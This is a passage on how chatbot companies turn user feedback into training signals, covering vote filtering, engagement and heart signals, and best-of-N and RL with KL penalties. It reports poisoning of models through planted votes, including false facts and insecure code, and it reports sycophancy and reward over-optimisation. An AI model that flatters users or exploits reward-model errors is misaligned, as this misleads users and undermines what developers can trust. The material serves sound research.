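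Shuster and colleagues mentioned Tay as a warning when they put BlenderBot 3 online in 2022. Because they planned to train in batches, they had time to inspect the logs before training on them. Xu and colleagues later analysed about 227,000 of the conversations. They classed some 60,000 as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. When they trained a small version of the model on every user message, its replies got lower scores from the reward model. Training on all the bot's messages helped only slightly.

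The team also asked crowdworkers to check users' feedback. The crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 83% of those without feedback, so a thumbs-up added little information. Complaints were more informative but still unreliable, since crowdworkers approved of 38% of the replies that users had called off-topic and 53% of those called nonsensical. Most of this disagreement seems honest, because feedback was only somewhat less reliable in adversarial conversations than in others.

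Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter out dishonest feedback. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users, half of them trolls. To find suspicious labels, they split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They could then drop single messages whose labels disagreed with the model, drop every message from users who disagreed too often, or do both. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test data.

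| Filter | Honest users only | Half the users flip most labels | Half the users send disguised abuse labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped most when the filter could also drop single messages from the users it kept. All three filters made results worse against disguised abuse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the model could not learn that the labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer filter on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3. It scored each message partly by its own content and partly by the sender's other messages, and it detected low-quality messages better than a filter that scored each message alone.

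Filtering real user feedback improved a reward model's accuracy only modestly, far less than training on a smaller number of careful, paid judgements. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it judged 80.7% of test replies correctly. Dropping the votes of users who often disagreed with the model raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on only 23,000 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered votes raised this to 89.2%.

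*CleanRM* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a few clean labels to correct a reward model trained on noisy ones. It argues that reward models memorise individual errors in feedback, and that reinforcement learning then passes those errors on to the chatbot. In its examples, chatbots trained with uncorrected reward models complied with prompts designed to get round their safety rules, while those trained with corrected reward models refused. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the correction helps.

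An attacker may need only a small number of votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user, with only ordinary messages and votes, could change what a model told everyone. In the simulation, models learned to favour false statements about an invented animal, false financial news and insecure computer code. On questions with two possible answers, the share of false answers about the animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. A company that checked only such scores would have missed the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when honest ones far outnumbered them, so a large user base is not in itself a defence.

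The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters and a simulated training process, without the filters a company might use. The effect was also weaker in open-ended answers. Insecure code appeared in 60% of these answers, but invented facts and false news rarely carried over. When planted examples made up half of a large training set, 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content. The experiments show that training on votes has a weakness, but not that anyone has exploited it in a deployed chatbot.

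How much user votes can distort a model depends on where they enter the training process. Meta's team has new replies written for old prompts and uses a model that predicts users' thumbs-up votes only to help choose among them. A vote therefore has less direct influence than in a system that trains on the reply the user approved. Companies can also limit how many votes they accept from one account, compare votes with judgements from paid raters, and test each new model for unexpected changes in the claims in its replies.

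Filters that look for disagreement can also flag unusual taste as bad faith. If most users reward flattery, a user who consistently marks it down will look unreliable, and the filter may discard her votes, though it would keep the nurse's thumbs-up for "I always answer".

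## Reading user behaviour as a preference signal

Even when every user is honest, a company has to interpret their behaviour. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Most people rarely give any, so companies also use implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour such as replying, leaving or asking for another answer. All of these signals can have causes other than the quality of the reply.

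### Replying and leaving

The most plentiful signal is whether the user writes again. Companies usually read another message as interest and silence as boredom. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, turned this into a simple rule for Chai's companion app. A reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. In a conversation with six replies from the chatbot, the labels come out like this:

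| Chatbot's reply | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages that follow | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Label if $K=1$ | engaging | engaging | engaging | engaging | engaging | not |
| Label if $K=3$ | engaging | engaging | engaging | not | not | not |

The table follows the paper's definition in words because the paper's printed formula puts one reply in both classes. Chai tried several values of $K$ and found that $K=2$ worked best.

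The label depends only on a reply's position in the conversation, so a dull third reply and a brilliant one get the same label if the user stays equally long. Users also leave for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as a bus arriving. Chai trained reward models on up to 24 million labelled replies, and with that much data many of these chance departures average out.

Averaging doesn't help when a reason for leaving tends to coincide with a certain kind of reply. For example, people often stop writing after a character wishes them good night, because they are going to bed. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to score "good night" lower than a question that keeps the user up.

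Technical problems also make people leave. When Chai deliberately delayed its replies by one second, average conversation length fell by 3%, and a two-second delay cut it by 6%. Logs from an evening when the servers were slow will therefore make the model's replies look worse than they were.

The rule also gives more weight to heavy users. With $K=1$, someone who stays for 200 replies contributes 199 positive examples and one negative, while a newcomer who leaves after two contributes one of each. Most of the positive examples come from people who already like the product, so the reward model partly learns what their conversations look like.

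Ilse's last message to the nurse, which promised a story, gets a negative label because the nurse didn't reply that night. It also wouldn't count as positive under Meta's ten-minute version of the signal. But the nurse came back the next evening, possibly for the story.

### Message length, session time and return visits

A company may read a long message as a sign of interest because it takes effort to write. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested length as a signal in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, and pointed out that a long message may be a tirade against the chatbot. Length also depends on the person and the device. Someone who writes role-play in full paragraphs will do so even after a mediocre reply, and someone typing on a phone will write short messages even after a good one.

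Session time includes the time people spend reading and thinking, which a count of messages leaves out. MiniMax reports that in its companion apps, session time predicted satisfaction well and the number of turns predicted it less well. It gives no figures and does not define satisfaction, so other companies would need to check this on their own users before relying on it. The claim is plausible, because a user can take many turns correcting a character who keeps getting her name wrong. But session time also rises when replies are longer and take more time to read, or when someone leaves the app open without using it.

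MiniMax also saw conversation turns drop sharply after the twentieth. It concluded that novelty drives shallow role-play and that long-term retention depends on a stable emotional connection, which it then set out to deepen. But in its own simulated conversations, the quality of most models fell after about turn 20, so users may have left because the character had become repetitive or confused. Which explanation a company accepts will determine whether it trains for emotional bonds or fixes the model's memory.

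Return visits are the signal closest to what a business wants, but the hardest to connect to any particular reply. The nurse may have returned partly because of the promised story, "I always answer", a notification on her phone, or another bad shift. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages and words a user would send, but could not train a useful model for either. A single reply contains too little information about what comes after it. Companies therefore tend to train on quick signals and use return visits to check the result.

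### The regenerate button

Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who asked for another answer had rejected the first one, so they labelled every regenerated reply as bad and every other reply as satisfactory. The "satisfactory" label is less reliable, because many users put up with a poor reply or never notice the regenerate button.

MiniMax, by contrast, found that people press the button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, and interpreted this as users trying to "curate their own 'perfect moment'". If that is right, a user may like the first version well enough and still want to see another, and Chai's rule gives negative labels mainly to the most emotional replies, where users care most about the wording.

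A log can often help to distinguish users who disliked a response from those who were only browsing. A user who returns to the first version after looking at three others was browsing. A user who takes the second version and moves on probably disliked the first, as the nurse did when Ilse suggested ringing her sister. The log still doesn't show why she disliked it, because she would have clicked the same way whether the suggestion was unwelcome or badly written.

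Regeneration measures something that continuation misses. In Chai's live tests, a reward model trained on regeneration lengthened conversations much less than one trained on continuation, but it brought more users back after a month.

### Stars, thumbs and hearts

Few people give explicit feedback, and those who do are not typical, although their feedback looks easier to interpret. Chai asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars. Of the ratings, 84.3% were four stars and only 1.6% were one star, so a reward model could be right more than 80% of the time by always predicting four stars. People who hate a chatbot also tend to leave before anyone asks them for a rating. The few low ratings may therefore be the most useful part of the data, and Chai got better results from predicting whether a reply would avoid one or two stars than from predicting whether it would get four.

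Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that hearts are even rarer, with about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receiving one. They chose hearts as a training signal partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

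The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but not for temperament. A cheerful person who enjoys talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the figures do not show that a model that receives more hearts will keep more users.

Users often react with a heart when they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. Refusals seldom received hearts, even when the assistant was right to refuse, and a light filter for such cases barely reduced the bias. Han and colleagues trained a model on the hearts anyway, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The model became bubblier, said goodbye more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

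Their reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average score on a fixed set of prompts closely tracked how often real users gave hearts to ten different models. This shows only that the reward model can predict hearts, some of which users sent to say goodbye. A company could easily mistake the result for proof that the signal is sound.

### Four biases in Meta's user-signal models

Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team met similar problems. They tried continuation, thumbs-up, hearts, thumbs-down and written feedback as signals, and kept the first two. They found four biases in the classifiers that predicted these signals.

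Feedback often comes late. When a character asks a clarifying question, users answer it, then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made that answer possible, but it gets no credit. Models trained on thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over short questions. In a companion app, this would favour a character that gives immediate advice about a user's sister over one that asks what happened between them.

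Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where people say "thank you" and "have a good night" and the characters tend to be flattering. The classifier then treats the flattery as the cause of the approval. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT after adding a thumbs-based reward. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

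The ratio of positive to negative feedback varies by type of conversation, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict feedback well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. Scoring by type doesn't affect how replies to the same message rank against each other, unless a reply changes the type of conversation. If romance attracts more thumbs-up, a flirtatious answer to a neutral message may score higher because it makes the conversation look romantic.

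A user's mood also carries over from earlier turns. If a user has been happy for ten minutes, the classifier predicts a thumbs-up for almost anything the character says next. Its score then reflects the earlier replies more than the reply being scored.

The team kept the classifiers out of reinforcement learning because a chatbot would learn to exploit these biases. They used two of the classifiers, but only to help choose fine-tuning examples. This is a sensible compromise, though some flattering replies can still be chosen.

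### How the choice of signal changes the replies

The best public comparison of implicit signals comes from Pang and colleagues, who used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot 3 and the messages users wrote back between August 2022 and January 2023. They tested whether the user replied, how long the message was, and its mood. One existing classifier sorted the messages into positive, neutral and negative, and another looked for emotions such as joy and anger. Both performed poorly on very short messages, so a message also had to contain at least five words to count as a success.

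Mood has a weakness as a signal because people write about their lives as well as about the chatbot. The nurse's message about her sister is sad, but Ilse did nothing wrong by asking whether she had eaten. If a company rewards only replies followed by cheerful messages, it penalises a character for letting people talk about their troubles.

For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would succeed. They then used it to pick the best of 20 candidate replies (best-of-N) from a version of BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary model's. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check for undesirable properties, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time. The table's second column gives the share of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the share they lost.

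| What the system rewarded | Preference over ordinary model | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary model) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The model's own probability | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
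| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Rewarding replies that kept the user writing made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people did not like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked users into answering. Rewarding replies that drew joyful answers from users halved the share of controversial replies, and people preferred the result. Some of the increase in questions comes from reranking, since it also appears when the system picks the model's most probable candidate.

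Best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged, so the model could already produce both the provocative character and the cheerful one, and the choice of signal determined which one people talked to. Training on such a signal would also change what the model writes before any selection.

The version whose training rewarded long messages won by the widest margin in the preference comparison, although it was as unfriendly as the version people did not prefer. A company that asks raters only which reply is better can therefore approve a change in the model's character without noticing it. It has to measure traits such as hostility separately from preference.

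The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests the team checked about 200 replies per version. With samples that small, the increase in unfriendly replies could easily be chance and the increase in controversial ones is borderline, while the drop under the joy signal is less likely to be chance. The direction of these changes makes sense, but the exact numbers are unlikely to be the same for another model.

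A less controversial chatbot is also not always better. Pang and colleagues warn that the joy signal could discourage conversations about injustice or everyday misfortune. The signal also increased the share of insincere replies from 20.0% to 22.5%.

### Learning from what users write

Users often give a reason in a follow-up message, which they can't do by clicking or leaving. A developer learns far more from "You forgot the second question" than from a thumbs-down. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labelled 26.5% as another attempt at the same request with some comment or correction, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, the first category made up 83% of messages.

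The team trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in two ways. The first used replies rewritten to meet the user's complaint, together with a persona, which is a model's summary of the user's tastes from past conversations. Training raised the quantity

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x,u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x,u)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid x,u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x,u)}\right]\right),$$

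where $y_c$ is the rewrite, $y_r$ the original reply, $u$ the persona and $p_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply the training separates the two replies. The quantity grows as the model shifts probability from the original to the rewrite, relative to where it started. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

The second method covers requests that drew no comment. For each one, the model wrote 64 replies, a reward model scored them in light of the persona, and the best and worst became a training pair. Ten people then compared replies to real requests. They preferred the trained models to the original Llama 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second.

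Users' comments accounted for only part of this improvement. In a control run, the model wrote new replies without seeing the comments, with the rest of the process unchanged. The team scored its models by how often another language model, OpenAI's o3, preferred their replies to ChatGPT's originals. That share rose from 32.5% to 46.3% without the comments and to 52.0% with them. On AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, the comments added only half a point.

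Filtering mattered more. The team used reward models to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original. Training on users' comments added 23.4 points on the team's own test with this filter and 2.5 points without it.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use follow-up messages without rewrites or a reward model. The model reads its old reply $y$ twice, once with only the conversation $x$ before it and once with the user's next message $o$ added as a hint. For each fragment $y_t$ of the reply, the method computes

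$$A_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,o,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the hint makes a fragment less likely, $A_t$ is negative and training makes the model less likely to write that fragment. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The extra words get negative values, but "yes" does not. When the user's next message is about something else, the values stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

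The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved slightly on the other main tests. When it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score reached 50.7% and its performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly. The gains are small, but they persisted on raw logs, where the rewrites by Jin and colleagues brought little improvement.

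The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish benign from hostile feedback, so a user who keeps rewarding evasive answers will get more of them.

### Useful or too noisy?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical. They labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples the researchers read, users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. A company that promoted every praised reply would therefore promote some answers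 the model should not have given.

Complaints looked more promising, so the team tested whether their content helped. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to old requests, either from scratch or with the user's complaint provided. The team then fine-tuned two smaller models on the results and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly simple questions, and on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

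| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training that used the complaints gave the best results on the easy test but the worst of any training method on the hard one, WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches the model to guess at what users want but haven't said. For example, when someone asks for a plot and then complains that the axis has no label, the model learns to add labels that nobody requested. This helps with vague requests, but WildBench's instructions are detailed, and a model that guesses may follow them less closely.

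Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the evaluation is at fault. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and damaged each in four ways, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. Then they asked a model to improve each damaged answer, with or without a hint from a simulated user. A large model repaired 86.3% of the errors without the hint and 95.6% with it. A small model repaired 42.7% without the hint and 77.9% with it. On 1,000 real conversations, the hint raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

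The team then asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better, without showing it the user's comment. In real cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written the revisions and 54% when the small model had. A model apparently also has trouble noticing errors as a judge if it cannot find them on its own. Evaluations that rely on such judges will therefore underrate feedback in the cases where it helps most.

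This explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that answers written with the complaint beat answers written from scratch 19% of the time when the automatic scorer was not given the complaint, and 48% when it was. Even 48% is no better than chance, and information the judge lacked is unlikely to explain a fall from 56.2 to 31.8 on WildBench.

The two teams also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a comment helps a model repair the answer it refers to, and it would be surprising if it didn't. They did not train a model on the repairs, so their results don't show that doing so would make a model better at new requests. Their figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for the damaged answers, because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem was fixed.

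The studies suggest that users' corrections are worth training on, but their praise mostly isn't. Corrections need filtering, and the usual filter is an automatic judge, which may discard corrections that the model could not have found without the user. Showing the judge the user's comment reduces this problem, and checking a sample of the discarded examples by hand would show how much remains.

A filter also has to separate comments that correct errors from those that express personal tastes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful information about herself, but a model trained on that comment would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

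The share of personal comments is probably higher in companion apps, but none of these studies used companion conversations. If the nurse had typed "don't tell me to ring her" instead of pressing the button, the log would have contained a clear correction in her own words. A rewritten response would follow that correction, and the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would make the suggestion less likely next time, whether or not it was good advice.

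## Training on the signal and knowing when to stop

After a company decides which user behaviour counts as approval, it has to decide how strongly to optimize the chatbot for that approval. It can use scores only to choose among replies the model already writes, or it can change the model's weights so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. The more strongly the company optimizes, the more it relies on the scores being right for replies that nobody has judged.

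### Turning comparisons into scores

Reward models trained on comparisons usually follow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one reply over the other:

$$P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

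If two replies have equal scores, each wins half the time. A reply that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. The loss given earlier for Meta's reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, is $-\log P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)$. It is 0.31 if the chosen reply $y_c$ leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so training corrects the model most where it ranked the replies wrongly.

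Reward models trained on behaviour output a probability instead, and a company can use either kind of score in any of the methods below.

### Choosing among several replies

Best-of-N is the mildest method, because it leaves the weights alone. To measure how far it moves a chatbot, one can compare the probability $p(y\mid x)$ that users see a reply with the probability $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that the unaided model, called the reference model, would have written it:

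$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Imagine all possible replies in order of score, with position $u$ running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $N$ draws lands at position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which for four draws is four times the ordinary density at the top and close to zero at the bottom. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies gives

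$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N=4$ this is $\ln 4-\tfrac34$, or about 0.64 nats. It is an upper limit because tied scores make the shift smaller. The limit rises to 1.20 nats for eight candidates and 1.84 for sixteen, so each doubling of the computation adds only about 0.6 nats.

Best-of-4 also cannot make any reply more than four times as likely as before. If the model would write something once in a million replies, users will see it at most four times in a million. But the selection repeats at every turn, so over a conversation with 50 replies the limit on KL divergence from the original model adds up to about 32 nats.

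### Chai's live tests

In 2023 Irvine and colleagues reported that best-of-N made conversations on Chai's app up to 70% longer and raised the share of users still active after 30 days by more than 30%. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. It wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model picked one. The team tested this system on live users against the same chatbot without the reward model. The conversation length tests ran for at least twelve hours, and the retention tests ran for 30 days with at least 10,000 new users per group.

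The 70% figure appears in the paper's summary, but the largest improvement in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The 70% may combine two tests. The reward model made conversations 51% longer in one, and using sixteen candidates instead of four made them 14% longer in the other. Compounding the two increases gives 71%. The paper also has an "X" in several places where a number should be, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

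Its more useful finding is that each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length. The team trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million logged replies. The largest dataset brought an improvement of about 50%, although 14 points of that came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. Each further gain of 11 points requires ten times as many replies, but the gains had not levelled off at 24 million, which gave Chai a reason to keep collecting logs.

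The retention test compared three reward models with the unaided chatbot.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for another answer | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All these changes are relative, so if 10 of every 100 new users previously stayed for a month, a 30% rise would mean that 13 now do. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third reward models may be equally good, but both are clearly better than the first.

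Chai normally ran a retention test only on systems that had set a new record for conversation length. Under that rule, the second reward model would probably never have reached that test, where it did twice as well as the first. Even mild optimization can go in the wrong direction if a company checks only a quick measure such as conversation length.

### Training the choice into the weights

Best-of-4 takes four times as much compute to write each reply. A company can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning candidates, so it learns to write similar replies on the first attempt. This method is also known as rejection sampling. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert counts it among the simpler tools.

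One round moves the model roughly as far as best-of-N would, but repeated rounds add up. If a model learned to imitate its best-of-4 replies perfectly, and the company again kept the best of four from the new model, the result would match best-of-16 from the original. A third round would match best-of-64, which has a KL divergence from the original model of at most about 3.2 nats. Real training imitates less perfectly, and the reward model usually changes between rounds, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the effect of mild selection can grow.

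Other methods state directly how much change a company will accept in return for a higher score. They look for the model $p_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the replies the new model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of change. The solution is

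$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each reply's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, divided by $Z(x)$. Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all replies, so the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution $p^*$ maximizes the objective because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and the second term is never positive and is zero only when $p_\theta=p^*$.

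Suppose Ilse, the lighthouse keeper, had only three possible replies to the nurse's message about her sister's wedding. "I always answer" scores one point, and the other two score zero. The last column gives entropy, $-\sum_y p\log p$, a measure of variety that rises as the model spreads its probability more evenly across the replies.

| | "I always answer" | "Ring your sister" | A joke about gulls | Distance (nats) | Entropy |
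|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.90 |
| $\beta=1$ | 23% | 26% | 51% | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 22% | 44% | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 45% | 18% | 37% | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 86% | 5% | 9% | 1.58 | 0.50 |

The same one-point advantage leads to very different characters depending on $\beta$, whether or not the advantage is deserved. If the reward model overrates a reply by one point, the formula multiplies that reply's weight by 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by 55 when $\beta=0.25$. With a weak penalty, the chatbot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the reward model's worst mistakes. This is how over-optimisation happens, in which the score keeps rising while what it was supposed to measure gets worse.

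Nie and colleagues traced one such mistake in Meta's characters, which often answered Hindi speakers in English because the reward model favored English replies. After the team collected comparisons to correct this bias and added Hindi examples to the training data, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team could fix this error because a reply in the wrong language is easy to notice, but an error that makes possessive replies score slightly too high is much harder to spot.

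Direct preference optimisation, which Jin and colleagues used on rewritten replies, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same conversation, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss then depends only on the two models' probabilities, so a company can train the chatbot directly on pairs of replies. But the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. After some training, the replies no longer resemble what the model would write, and the comparisons provide little information about its new behavior.

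Online reinforcement learning solves this by having the model write new replies throughout training. Meta's team settled on a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It scores several replies to the same prompt, makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, and limits how much a single update can change the model.

Chai Research presents reinforcement learning as a way to get the quality of best-of-N from a single reply. It can also go much further than best-of-N. Repeated updates can make a one-in-a-million reply one in 100,000, then one in 1,000, until the model writes it all the time. If the reply scored well only because of an error, the penalty is the only part of the loop that will correct this.

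In Meta's version, the penalty is weaker than the formula suggests. The reference is a moving average of the starting model and later stages of training, so it shifts as the chatbot changes. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes more than how far it ends up from where it started. The team also trained only the last reply to a fixed conversation, so a reply isn't directly rewarded or penalized for what the user does five messages later.

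### What Meta's fifteen versions achieved

Meta's team produced a new version of the model roughly once a month. After the supervised fine-tuning already described, the team used direct preference optimisation on a small set of pairs to make urgent fixes to safety and style, then online reinforcement learning to increase engagement. In an A/B test, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) produced 1.5% more breadth than an online version of direct preference optimisation, probably because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies in a group.

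Before the public launch, the team relied mainly on comparisons by people. The characters' win rate against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. People preferred each new version to the one before in only 50.2% to 52.5% of cases. Win rates based on the reward model were higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%, including 57.4% for version 4, where people saw practically no difference. Part of each apparent gain therefore showed up only in the reward model's scores, months before this caused a problem with users.

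After the launch, the team judged versions by breadth and depth of engagement in A/B tests. If user $i$ was active in $a_i$ of the week's $T$ periods and had a total amount of use $S_i$, then for a group of $n$ users

$$\text{breadth}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i}{T},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with }S_i>0}.$$

The lift is the percentage by which a metric is higher in the group with the new model than in the group with the old one. Depth, the average number of messages per active user, should be measured alongside breadth because it leaves out people who stop using the product. If one user sends 100 messages a week and another sends 2, depth is 51. If the second user quits, depth rises to 100.

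The win rates in the table measure how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on prompts from real users and on prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
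| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven versions as successes, including version 8, which lowered breadth slightly, though by less than the margin of error. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly raised both breadth and depth, and no single version had the best result on both.

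Some of the gains did not come from training on preferences. Version 9 introduced images on request, and the team credits this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, that version's entire gain. In version 10, characters began sending images unprompted, and the team names this as the main reason for the improvement. The later versions are better evidence that the training worked, but even there, a week is too short to tell lasting interest from curiosity about a changed character.

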